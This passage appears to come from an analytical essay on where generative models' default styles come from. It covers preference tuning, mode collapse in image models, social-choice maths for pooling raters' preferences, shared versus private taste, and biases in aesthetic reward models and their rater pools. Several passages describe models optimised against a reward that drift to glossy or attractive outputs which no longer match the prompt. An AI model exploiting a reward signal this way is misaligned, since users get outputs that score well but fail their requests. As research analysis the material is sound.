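- landscapes and animals in dramatic light

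The researchers call the result "visual elevator music". The final pictures do repeat a few themes, but the count of 12 is uncertain. The sorting algorithm divides any collection into as many groups as the user requests, and the researchers chose 12 by looking for the point where adding groups brought little further improvement. The same procedure gave roughly 15 to 20 groups for the runs at a single temperature, more than for all the runs together, which is odd if it is counting real endpoints. Comparing how far apart the runs were at the start and at the end would give stronger evidence.

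A loop also exaggerates any bias in it. Suppose that on each cycle, a picture without a lighthouse has a 3% chance of turning into a picture of one, and a picture of a lighthouse has a 1% chance of turning into something else. Among runs that start without a lighthouse, 3% show one after the first cycle and about 74% after 100 cycles, close to the long-run share of 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. The loop can therefore reveal even slight biases towards particular motifs, but it is a poor guide to how often a single request will produce them. Hintze and colleagues point out that people behave similarly. When participants in experiments pass stories or pictures along a chain from memory, the content drifts towards what they already expect.

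The experiment does not show that preference tuning is the cause. Nobody rated anything during the runs, the models' parameters stayed fixed, and no model was compared before and after tuning. Hintze and colleagues suspect the training data, which may contain too many stock photographs and tourist pictures, but they didn't vary the data to test this. They repeated the experiment with other models, including Stable Diffusion v1.5, whose family was trained on pictures that had passed LAION's aesthetic cut-off, so human taste could also have influenced the results through this filtering.

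The captioner may also affect which images the loop produces. LLaVA was instructed to describe each picture in "vivid, artistic terms" in no more than 50 words. Repeating this request for a style 100 times might well turn an ordinary coast into a stormy one. When Hintze and colleagues combined four image models with four captioners, the choice of captioner explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the captions changed from step to step, while the choice of image model explained 0.2%. Some of this difference is expected because the measure uses the captions, but it is still hard to attribute the lighthouses to the image model alone. To test the effect of preference tuning, researchers would need to run the loop twice with the same captioner, once with an image model from before tuning and once with the tuned version.

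*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) found that a separate loop of this kind stabilised quickly. From the second cycle on, each picture's similarity to the previous one was generally above 0.75. This supports the idea that loops settle down, but the measure compares successive pictures within a run, so it doesn't show whether different runs end in the same place.

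### Variety before and after preference tuning

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares Black Forest Labs' image model FLUX.1-dev before and after tuning. The researchers used several methods to tune the model to score well on HPS-v2.1, a reward model trained on people's choices between images. They call it "preference mode collapse" when a model converges on a narrow range of high-scoring pictures.

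To measure variety, Chen and colleagues wrote 3,200 prompts in four sets of 800, which ask for varied faces, artistic styles, layouts and photographic tones. Each set has its own measure, and in the table, lower scores mean more variety for faces while higher scores mean more variety for the other three. DanceGRPO, Flow-GRPO and SRPO are existing tuning methods, and D²-Align is the one they propose.

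| Version of the model | Similarity of faces | Coverage of styles | Spread of layouts | Variation in tone | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this tuning | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.310 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.361 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.367 |
| SRPO | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 | 0.296 |
| D²-Align | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 | 0.343 |

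Flow-GRPO raised the reward score most and cut the coverage of styles by three-quarters. But its pictures scored lower than the original model's on a separate automatic measure of aesthetic appeal (5.888 against 6.417) and on a test of whether pictures contain what the prompt describes (0.517 against 0.663). One would expect this if the model had learned the quirks of one reward model, which Chen and colleagues say gives higher scores to smooth, glossy pictures.

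The other rows show that preference tuning does not always reduce variety. SRPO increased the coverage of styles, but its reward score fell below the starting level, so it may have avoided the collapse by not optimising this reward very far. D²-Align raised both reward and variety. It first learns a correction to the reward model's representation of the prompt, to offset the bias towards gloss, and then tunes the image model against the corrected score. This result suggests that much of the loss of variety comes from the reward model's biases rather than from optimisation itself. However, Chen and colleagues designed both the method and the benchmark, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

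When Chen and colleagues added a second score to the reward, for how well the picture matches the prompt, Flow-GRPO's coverage of styles rose from 0.044 to 0.133, but DanceGRPO's fell from 0.130 to 0.108.

This study's prompts specify a style or tone, so the benchmark measures the model's range on request and gives only limited evidence about its defaults. A model with a strong default could still score well by producing every requested style. The first row also isn't necessarily a base model, because FLUX.1-dev's developer may have tuned it before release.

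*Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) examines the default look more directly by comparing pictures made from the same prompt. It measures how much their content varies and how different they look, the latter with a metric designed to approximate human perception. Pictures varied less on both measures under standard direct preference optimisation than under the paper's own method, and the gap grew during training. The paper attributes this to the standard method narrowing towards a few high-scoring kinds of picture.

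Preference tuning may also produce parts of the look that no rater liked. Direct preference optimisation rewards the model for widening the gap in probability between a chosen picture and a rejected one, relative to where the model started. If the model initially gives each picture a probability of 2%, and tuning lowers the chosen one to 1% and the rejected one to 0.1%, the training objective improves because the chosen picture is now ten times as likely as the rejected one. But 2.9 percentage points of probability have moved to pictures the rater never saw. Lee and colleagues observed this pattern with several mixtures of preference data while training Krea 2, and report that the drift eventually caused fine-grained visual artifacts. In *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025), standard direct preference optimisation drifted towards oversaturated or distorted images as training continued, which suggests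 that oversaturation is at least partly a fault of the method.

The default look can also arise before supervised fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues say that high saturation and poor texture were common in versions of Krea 2 from before that stage, and that fine-tuning on a small set of hand-picked images helped to correct them. They also found that even a small proportion of AI-generated pictures in the pretraining data biased the model's output, so they trained classifiers to remove such pictures. A developer who doesn't filter them out may reproduce another model's look, much as language models can pick up style by training on one another's answers.

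### Web pages

Language models make visual choices when they design web pages, because they write the layout, colours and fonts as code. Anthropic's *Improving frontend design through Skills*, published in November 2025, says that language models asked for a landing page without further guidance almost always use Inter (a plain sans-serif typeface), purple gradients on a white background, and very little animation, and that this makes the pages immediately recognisable as machine-made.

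Anthropic's explanation is "distributional convergence". Safe designs that work everywhere and offend nobody dominate the web pages in the training data, so Claude, its language model, produces them unless told otherwise. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. If a fifth of the relevant pages in the training data used the Inter font, a model that sampled in proportion would use it about a fifth of the time. Something else must make a common choice nearly constant. Preference tuning can do that, as the arithmetic of a weak penalty shows, and so can settings that make a model favour its most likely next token. Anthropic doesn't compare versions of Claude from before and after tuning, so its account doesn't establish the cause.

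Anthropic reports that telling Claude to avoid Inter and Roboto, two common typefaces, immediately improved the results, and that a prompt asking only for more interesting fonts seemed to improve other parts of the design. The company then wrote a prompt of about 400 tokens covering fonts, colour, motion and backgrounds, and packaged it as a "skill", a file of instructions that Claude loads when a task calls for it. The article shows a landing page, a blog and an administrator's dashboard with and without the skill, which replaced standard fonts and flat or purple backgrounds with distinctive type and layered or dark backgrounds. Anthropic chose these three examples for an article promoting a product feature, and it gives no count of how often the fonts changed and no user ratings.

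Claude then settled on new defaults. The 400-token prompt warns that Claude still tends to converge on common choices across pages, such as the typeface Space Grotesk. Anthropic's shorter prompt about fonts had listed Space Grotesk as a good choice, so such instructions may have encouraged the habit. *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat* quotes instructions that it attributes to Claude Design, an Anthropic design tool. The instructions list Fraunces as an overused typeface, though neither prompt in the November article mentions it. If the quotation is accurate, banning one default seems to have led to another, which developers then had to ban.

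Asking a model to avoid the font Inter gives one user a less familiar page, but if thousands of users ask and all get Space Grotesk, their pages will still look alike. Anthropic's *Frontend Design* plugin, which applies this kind of guidance automatically when someone asks for an interface, could have the same effect on a larger scale, though it tells Claude to vary its choices.

### Where the evidence for images is thinner

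There is reasonably good evidence that image models can fall back on a small set of motifs and that some kinds of preference tuning sharply reduce the variety of their pictures. It is much less clear how much of the AI look in widely used products comes from preference tuning, because saturation, at least, can arise at several stages, and human photographers often use blur too.

Research on prose has better comparisons than research on images, with matched base and tuned models and human text for the same prompts. Most before-and-after results for images come from papers that propose a remedy, so their authors have a reason to choose settings in which the problem is severe. *Krea 2* (Lee, Millon and colleagues, 2026), the public code for an image model, offers a "Raw" version for research on later training and a "Turbo" version for everyday use. Outside researchers could compare the two,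 but Turbo has presumably also been distilled to make it faster, so a difference in style could have more than one cause.

The image studies also measure overall variety more than individual features. Unlike the vocabulary studies, they don't compare how often features such as blurred backgrounds or centred subjects appear in generated pictures and in pictures people made of the same things. Such a count would be easy for web pages, since the fonts and colours are written in the code, and it would show whether human designers use Inter as often as the models do.

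## What it would mean for a default to be an aggregate of taste

For a default to reflect the combined taste of a model's users, it has to be based on an aggregate of taste, which is a single ranking of styles computed from the preferences of a whole population. To compute one, a developer has to decide who belongs to the population, find out what each person prefers, and choose a rule that turns those preferences into a ranking. The simplest rule is to have everyone score each style and average the scores.

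### A worked example

Suppose a model with 100 users can write in three styles. Style A is spare, style B is ornate, and style C lies between them. Each user scores every style out of 10.

| | Style A | Style B | Style C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 users who love spare prose | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| 45 users who love ornate prose | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 users who like the middle style best | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Average over all 100 | 5.45 | 5.45 | 6.1 |

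C has the highest average, so a developer who goes by averages would make it the default, though only 10 people rank it first. The other 90 get a style they score at 6 when their favourite is a 10. If the model gave each user their own favourite, the average would be 9.7, which is 3.6 points higher. No better method of choosing the default could close that gap, because it comes from giving one default to people who disagree.

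The result also depends on the rule for combining preferences, so "the combined taste of the users" is incomplete until someone picks one. If only first choices count, A and B tie on 45 and C comes last. If the aim is to protect the least satisfied users, C wins easily, because nobody scores it below 6. Averaging also assumes that one person's 10 means as much as another's, which is hard to check.

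Now suppose the developer asks a panel of 100 raters instead of all the users, with 80 from the first group, 10 from the second and 10 from the third. A wins with an average of 8.6, against 6.1 for C and 2.3 for B. The developer sees a high score and broad agreement. Among the real users, A still averages 5.45, and 45 of them give it a 1. The developer applied the same rule correctly in both cases, but the second result mostly reflects the first group's taste.

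### Compromises and favourites

The two outcomes suggest a way to tell an aggregate from a slice. C is a compromise that few people rank first but nearly everyone accepts, while A is one group's favourite. So a default might be an aggregate if hardly anyone loves or hates it, and a slice if one group loves it and another can't stand it.

The test can go wrong in both directions. If 80% of the users really loved spare prose, A would be the correct aggregate. The more serious flaw is that people within a slice can disagree. A panel might consist entirely of people who like spare prose, half of whom want it clipped and half of whom want it dry and formal. Their average may well favour something in between that few of them love and none of them dislikes. It would look like a compromise, even though the panel included nobody who likes ornate prose. Anthropic's account of Claude's web pages, that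 safe designs offend nobody, is ambiguous in the same way because it doesn't specify the group. A plain font might be a compromise across everyone who reads web pages, or only across the people who design landing pages for software companies.

The same problem arises with a judge whose scores are close to an average. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) found that AI ratings of beauty were closer to the average human rating than to any one person's, although they were about 1.3 to 1.4 points higher on a nine-point scale. The AI ratings predicted individuals' ratings no better than the human average did. Such a judge could stand in for the average of the people in the study, but its closeness to that average isn't evidence that it represents anyone else. We would need to know who the raters were to tell whether their average reflects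 the taste of a broad population or only of one group.

### What standard preference learning computes

Preference tuning doesn't usually average scores out of 10. The reward model learns from comparisons pooled across raters, and it doesn't know who made which comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". The rater's identity is one example. They proved that a reward model trained in the standard way ranks outputs by a voting rule called the Borda count:

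$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible outputs, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is how many there are, and $p(a,b)$ is the share of raters who choose $a$ over $b$. An output's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins.

The reason is in how the Bradley-Terry formula fits pooled data. With unlimited comparisons and every pair equally likely to come up, the best-fitting scores make each output's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

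$$\sum_{b}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

The left side rises with $r(a)$, so an output that wins more comparisons must have a higher score. The theorem also assumes that the reward model can assign any score to any output. Real training only approximates these conditions.

In the worked example, C wins 55% of its comparisons with each rival, while A and B each win 47.5% overall. The Borda count and the average agree here, but they can disagree badly, as in a second example with only two groups, where everyone likes the middle style almost as much as their favourite.

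| | Style A | Style B | Style C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 users | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 45 users | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Average score | 5.95 | 5.05 | 9 |
| Share of comparisons won | 55% | 45% | 50% |

A wins the Borda count, although 45 users score it at 1 and all 100 score C at 9. The comparisons record that 55 users prefer A to C, but not how slight that preference is. So the Borda count doesn't always pick the compromise, although *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes it as favouring consensus candidates and broadly acceptable second choices.

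Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a college admissions assistant on its customers' choices. Most of the customers are well off and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which is a small gain for most customers and a large loss for the few who need the money. But the researchers also point out that giving more weight to strong feelings could be dangerous, because it would favour whoever has the most extreme preferences.

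They also show that the Borda count ranks outputs in the same order as the average if people's disagreements are random and equally wide for every output. Without such an assumption, no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the order of the averages, however much data it has. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes Shirali and colleagues' related finding that pooled training differs from averaging individuals' choice probabilities by an amount that depends on how widely their preferences vary.

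The Borda count also depends on which outputs the raters compare. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that adding similar options can change the winner. Suppose we add a fourth option to the first example, style A with a few spelling mistakes, which everyone likes slightly less than A. If people reliably pick the clean version, A now wins 100% of its comparisons with the flawed copy, 50% with B and 45% with C, for an average of 65%. C stays at 55%, so A becomes the default even though no one's taste has changed. Something like this could happen in practice if many of the answers that raters see are weak attempts at one style, because good attempts at that style would easily beat them.

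Raters can also have a reason to misreport their taste. In the second example, the 45 users who love ornate prose could claim to like C best. C would then win 72.5% of its comparisons and become the default, giving those users a style they score at 9 instead of one they score at 1. Paid raters may not care enough to do this, but people who vote on models they use might.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose having the reward model estimate a spread of scores for each output instead of a single number. They tested this on comparisons that raters had made under two instructions, one to favour helpful answers and the other harmless ones. In one version of the method, the answers themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two sets were mixed. A developer could use the same method to detect a split between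 raters who prefer spare prose and raters who prefer ornate prose, but it would miss the tastes of people who never rated anything.

### How much satisfaction a pooled default can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) asked how bad the result of pooling preferences can get. In their account, standard training constructs a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everyone's choices, then tunes the model to please that user. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average satisfaction any single policy could achieve to the average the training method achieves. A policy is a fixed mix of outputs that everyone receives. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, while 2 means users may get only half the average satisfaction that was possible.

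The analysis allows for people sometimes picking the output they like less. Each user has a score between 0 and 1 for every output, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that they pick one output over another, based on the difference in scores multiplied by a constant $s$. (The paper calls this constant $\beta$, but here $\beta$ already stands for the drift penalty in the preference-tuning formula above.) The larger $s$ is, the more reliably people pick the output they like better.

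Inconsistent choices are useful because people choose almost evenly between options they like almost equally, so the data carry some information about how much they care. In the second example, with the scores divided by 10 and $s$ set to 4, a user who prefers A to C by 0.1 picks A only 60% of the time, while a user who prefers C to A by 0.8 picks C 96% of the time. When all users' choices are pooled, C beats A in 65% of comparisons and wins the Borda count. If $s$ is 40, even a user with the slight preference for A picks it 98% of the time, so that information disappears and A wins again.

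Gölz and colleagues showed that some loss is unavoidable. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

which is about 1.08 when $s$ is 1, 2.07 when $s$ is 4, and 5 when $s$ is 10. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of outputs that no other mix beats on average in head-to-head comparisons, achieves this limit. Standard preference tuning does worse. When nothing limits how far the model may drift, its distortion is at least about $s$ for large $s$. Once developers limit the drift, as they do in practice, the distortion can grow exponentially with $s$. Direct preference optimisation has the same distortion as standard tuning in this analysis.

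These are worst cases. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a later paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, is more reassuring. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The later one examines a version of standard tuning that caps the reward, and finds that the outcome depends on whether the outputs in the comparisons resemble those the model produced before tuning. If they match, the tuned model can be nearly as good on average as the best possible policy. If they don't, some loss is unavoidable, but it stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. A developer whose raters compare the model's own answers is therefore in a better position than one who uses comparisons of other models' answers. Disagreement among users doesn't usually ruin the result by itself.

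A distortion of 1 does not remove the loss from giving everyone the same default. In the first worked example, choosing A instead of C gives a ratio of 6.1 to 5.45, or 1.12. Choosing C gives the best possible ratio, 1, but the users' favourites would have averaged 59% more than C does. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) make the same point in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, using two equally common types of user who each value only their preferred response out of two. Any one policy used for both types averages one half, while giving each type its preferred response averages 1.

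Brodkey and colleagues also tested how pooled methods affect particular groups, using real ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They turned the ratings into one simulated comparison per person, used each method to choose a mix of coffees to serve, and checked the result on other people's ratings. Each mix had to stay fairly close to serving the four coffees at random. They compared results for the whole population and for five overlapping groups, defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. For each group, they divided the satisfaction from the best single mix for that group by the satisfaction from the method's mix.

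For the worst-served group, this ratio averaged 1.28 under Nash learning, 1.12 when the coffees came at random, and 1.08 under Brodkey and colleagues' method, which could serve different mixes to different groups. Compared with serving coffees at random, learning a single mix for everyone raised satisfaction overall but lowered it in several groups. This shows how an aggregate can leave some people worse off, though the size of the effect may not generalize because the researchers had seen some of the data when they chose the groups.

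In a companion test, a language model rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while imitating people with different backgrounds and tastes in writing. Random answers did much worse than Nash learning (1.74 against 1.36), partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong. An aggregate is more useful when the options differ in quality than when they differ only in taste.

### How much taste people share

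All of this matters less if people mostly like the same things. Researchers in aesthetics separate shared taste, the part of people's preferences they agree on, from private taste, the part particular to each person. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* credits Hönekopp with a method for estimating how much each contributes.

In *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018) had different participants judge pictures of faces, natural landscapes, building exteriors, interiors and artworks. According to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018), people rated how pleasing the pictures were, and in another task pressed keys rapidly to keep their favourites on the screen. Both tasks gave the same order, with agreement highest for faces, followed by landscapes, and very little for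 architecture or art.

Careless answers are unlikely to explain the low agreement about paintings, because Vessel and colleagues found that participants repeated their own judgments about equally well for every kind of picture. In a second experiment, the same people judged landscapes and the outsides of buildings, and again agreed more about the landscapes. Vessel and colleagues suggest that faces and landscapes matter in similar ways to everyone's behaviour, while responses to buildings and art draw on each person's own experience.

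*About the Need for a More Adequate Way to Get an Understanding* cites estimates from other research that private taste accounts for about 40% of preferences for faces and 75% of preferences for artworks. It also reports Hönekopp's finding that about half of the variance in judgments of facial attractiveness is shared among people from the same culture. The numbers depend on the pictures and the people judging them, but even for faces a large part of taste is private.

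How well an average represents people's tastes depends as much on the kind of disagreement as on its size. Two people may differ only in how strongly they care about a feature, or one may like what the other dislikes. An average suits the first kind much better. In *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, Higashi (2026) tested for both kinds in ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. For faces, people differed in how much weight they gave various features, but Higashi detected no reversals, where one person likes a feature that another dislikes. In one dataset, where 60 people each rated 5,500 faces, nobody's taste ran against the average overall.

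For artworks, by contrast, the main source of disagreement among 553 raters was whether they preferred abstract or figurative art. The raters as a group leaned one way, but 28% leaned the other. That minority didn't form a separate camp, because preferences varied continuously, with a single peak near the middle. The two opposed groups in the worked example are therefore a simplification, but for real artworks the average preference can still be the opposite of what a large minority prefers.

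That 28% doesn't generalize to everyone. When 129 university students in Japan and China rated 2,345 of the same artworks, their tastes differed much less. On a stricter measure, the share of people whose overall taste ran against the average, the figure was 3.1% among the students and 9.6% in the first sample. Higashi couldn't tell whether culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale caused the difference. A developer's panel can therefore agree simply because of who is on it, so its agreement is weak evidence that users would agree.

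These studies don't directly test prose style or the look of generated pictures. Both are products of human culture, so they are probably closer to paintings and buildings than to faces. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* extends the pattern to sound, with 22 classical singers performing melodies as lullabies, pop songs and opera arias. People may also agree more about subjects than about how to treat them. *Taxonomy of Individual Variations in Aesthetic Responses to Fractal Patterns* describes earlier work by Vessel and Rubin, who found that people agreed more about pictures of real things than about abstract ones and attributed this to the meanings that viewers share. If that is right, a default subject such as a sunset would be easier to defend as an aggregate of taste than a default treatment such as saturated colour.

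### Attractive faces and biases that raters share

People agree most about faces, so an aggregate should represent their taste best there. But a pooled score also passes on any error the raters share. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) studied one such error, the tendency to judge a picture as better when the face in it is attractive.

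Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces, either by image quality or by aesthetic preference. The participants believed that a computer had generated all the faces, but half were real photographs. Afterwards, they rated how attractive each face was. The researchers then compared the two real photographs in each set, which they assumed were similar in quality. Under both instructions, people tended to give a higher rank to the face they found more attractive, though the effect was weaker when they were ranking by quality. Since the ratings came second, some participants may have rated a face as attractive because they had just ranked it highly, which could explain part of the effect.

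People can legitimately favor an attractive face when asked about their aesthetic preference, but doing so is a mistake when they are asked about image quality. Averaging over more people wouldn't remove this error, because averaging only cancels errors that point in different directions, and this one points the same way across people.

To see how this would affect a public ranking of image models, Mannering and colleagues used the participants' choices to simulate contests scored with Elo ratings, a system from chess. When attractive generated faces competed against less attractive real ones, the generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, which under the usual Elo formula means winning about two contests in three. When the real faces were more attractive, they finished only about 12 points ahead. The difference in attractiveness was much smaller in the second match-up, so the two results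 aren't directly comparable, but ratings also rose with attractiveness when the researchers varied the gap.

Reward models had a similar tendency. Mannering and colleagues edited 100 portraits to strengthen or weaken 40 attributes one at a time, and scored the resulting 16,000 pictures. For four of the five reward models trained on human preferences, making a face more attractive correlated with the score more strongly than changing any other attribute, at 0.49 to 0.68. The exception was ImageReward, with a correlation of 0.30. The instructions to its raters had put the least emphasis on personal taste. LAION's aesthetic predictor, which Mannering and colleagues treat as a control with no human preference data, showed no clear pattern. It isn't a clean control, because it learned from people's ratings of how much they liked pictures.

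They then used such scores to tune two image models. As training went on, the generated faces became more attractive, as measured by a separate network trained on human labels, and also younger and more female. This is good evidence that the bias affects the images, although the link between the 47 participants and the tuned models is indirect, because the reward models were trained on other people's choices.

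Another test used the reward model without changing the image models' parameters. For the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", the researchers repeatedly adjusted each picture's initial random noise to increase its reward score. With PixArt-α, an open image model, predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward score rose even though the picture no longer matched the prompt. The result shows how strongly this reward can override a user's words when a developer optimises for it directly, but not how often an ordinary tuned model would do so.

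Mannering and colleagues propose that a score should depend on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it, and they correct scores with a simple formula based on predicted attractiveness. For pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this reduced the correlation between attractiveness and one reward model's score from 0.33 to 0.09. A developer who applies such a correction is no longer just aggregating the raters' choices, but also deciding that one of the reasons behind them shouldn't count.

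## Whose ratings the default rests on

An average represents only the people whose ratings went into it. Caldas Vianna argues in *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste* that the ratings behind image models come from a very select group, because the people who vote on rating sites and chat forums are mostly those who are already interested in synthetic images and know where to vote. The claim is easiest to check for LAION's aesthetic predictor, because its makers left enough public traces for outsiders to reconstruct how they built it.

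### The ratings behind LAION's predictor

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues did this in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, using blog posts, code, datasets and an unlisted video. The predictor learned from three sets of ratings.

| Set of ratings | Images | Share of all images | Average ratings per image | Who gave the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA) | 255,530 | 60% | 210.1 | Members of an English-language photography contest site |
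| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC) | 146,372 | 34% | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 6% | 1.48 | 18 LAION volunteers |

(Schuhmann gave a lower figure for the logos, 15,000.)

The photography scores average about 210 votes per picture, so one eccentric voter barely changes them. In the other two sets, the median picture has a single rating, so its score is one person's opinion. In SAC, the 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of the ratings.

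Photographers cast about 54 million votes, or 99.6% of the total, but their share of the influence on the predictor was much smaller. Each picture had one averaged score in training, so a picture with one rating could count as much as a picture with 210. About 50 people determined the scores of roughly 30% of the pictures, and would have had that share of the influence if all pictures had equal weight. Taylor and colleagues describe the three sets as equally weighted, which would give the 18 logo volunteers a third of the influence. But in the video, Schuhmann says only that he got the best results by including every dataset once, which fits equal weight per picture better.

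The predictor is therefore partly an aggregate, but of ratings from narrow groups of people. AVA's voters were photographers on an English-language website, at a time when less than a third of the world's population was online. According to SAC's documentation, its participants were mostly AI developers and enthusiasts, probably living in the United States and Europe, and their ratings would lean towards fantasy and other "nerdy" tastes. That description is an informed guess, because nobody surveyed the participants. Averaging 210 photographers' votes removes their individual quirks but keeps whatever they have in common, just as the average of the 80-10-10 panel kept the taste of its largest group.

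The votes didn't all measure the same thing either. In SAC and LAION-Logos, people rated how much they liked a picture, while contest voters judged how good it was as an entry on a theme, such as skyscapes. Murray and colleagues, who published AVA in 2012, found that contests on themes like fear drew lower scores, and that pictures that divided the voters tended to be unconventional, so they released the full spread of votes for each picture. LAION's predictor learned only from the averages, so it can't distinguish a picture that everyone rates 5 from one that half the voters rate 1 and the other half 9.

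Schuhmann then chose between several versions of the predictor by looking at how they sorted LAION's pictures. He picked a simple linear model, which according to his announcement gave the most appealing results "in our subjective view", although some of the alternatives predicted the human ratings slightly more accurately. Taylor and colleagues go too far in concluding that the predictor follows the taste of one man, since all the candidates had learned from other people's ratings and their errors differed only slightly.

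### How the predictor scores art

Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on two art collections to find out what it scores highly. One was WikiArt, an online encyclopedia whose 81,444 images are mostly western art from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. They focused on images that scored at least 6.5, the cut-off for LAION's most selective subset.

| Style in WikiArt | Images | Median score | Images scoring 6.5 or more |
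|---|---|---|---|
| Impressionism | 13,060 | 5.89 | 646 |
| Realism | 10,733 | 5.87 | 634 |
| Cubism | 2,235 | 5.50 | 12 |
| Pop Art | 1,483 | 5.05 | 2 |
| Abstract Expressionism | 2,782 | 4.96 | 0 |

This is good evidence that the predictor gives higher scores to realistic, representational art. The pattern also holds for individual artists. Of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, a French painter of city scenes, 208 reached 6.5, compared with one of 762 by Picasso and none of 479 by Dalí. Cityscapes had the highest median score of any subject, at 5.97, but their number of top scores is a less reliable guide to how the predictor rates the subject, because Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, another French cityscape painter, together had 376 works above 6.5. If WikiArt files all of these as cityscapes, the two painters account for 70% of the top-scoring cityscapes.

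The second collection, 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, allows a comparison by region. No work from the departments of African, ancient American and Oceanian, Egyptian, Islamic or ancient West Asian art reached 6.5. European Paintings had the highest median, 5.73. Taylor and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards western art. They treat Japanese prints as an exception, which they link to a long western fascination with the East.

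The museum scores are weaker evidence of regional bias than they first appear, because the departments hold different kinds of objects. Greek and Roman art had the lowest median, 4.29, although it is central to the western tradition. European sculpture and decorative arts had a median of 4.72, almost the same as the 4.71 for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. Of the 177 works that scored at least 6.5, 72 were oil paintings, 60 were Japanese woodblock prints, 26 were watercolours and 15 were photographs. The predictor could produce most of this pattern by giving low scores to photographs of vases, masks and statues, and Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that its high scores for flat, figurative art may be part of the explanation. A fairer test would compare only flat pictures, such as Persian miniatures and European paintings.

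Taylor and colleagues also examined LAION's own filtered collection. Pictures whose captions mention women were more likely than chance to score 6.5 or higher, while those mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. Pictures whose captions mention Christians, Hindus or Buddhists also did better than those mentioning Jews or Muslims. These results cover pictures that developers have used for training, but captions are an imperfect guide to who is in them. People rarely write that someone is white, for example, so captions can't reliably show how the predictor treats pictures of white people.

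The scores are well established, but Taylor and colleagues infer the origin of the biases. They plausibly trace them to western photographers and AI enthusiasts, but a training set made up mostly of photographs could teach a predictor to reward realism regardless of who rated the pictures. The predictor also relies on numerical summaries from another model, CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions and could have introduced other biases. Retraining the predictor without one of the three sets, or with new people rating the same pictures, would help separate these causes. It is also unclear how much these biases affect current products. Stability AI's documentation for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, released in 2024, describes the training data only as a variety of data, including synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data".

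### How HPSv3 selects its raters and comparisons

The image reward model that Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) present in *HPSv3* rests on a much more organised rating effort. They found that an open-source aesthetic predictor, apparently LAION's, strongly favoured oil paintings, and they trained their own predictor on 20,000 newly rated images to select photographs for the project. For the reward model, they assembled 1.17 million comparisons between pictures made for the same prompt.

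To qualify as a rater, a person had to agree with professionals. Twenty professional artists judged 600 pairs of pictures, and each candidate had to match their verdict on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn at random from that set. Someone guessing would pass about 0.6% of the time, so the test does screen out careless people. But it also screens by taste. If the pairs are independent, the chance of passing depends on how often a person's own choices match the artists':

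| How often a candidate agrees with the artists | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 96% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 60% | 5% |

The artists' own rate of agreement was 80%. If this means a typical artist matched the group's verdict on 80% of pairs, more than a third of the artists would have failed the test.

The supplement to *HPSv3* reports that 88.95% of the raters were between 18 and 40 years old, and 56% were women. They included students, freelancers, artists, teachers and engineers, but the paper doesn't give their countries. Ma and colleagues present the age range as an advantage because young people know current fashions, and write that the ratings capture the preferences of "fashion-conscious consumers". Such consumers are only part of the population, so their preferences are a reasonable target for a company that sells to them but an odd basis for a score meant to represent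 human preference in general.

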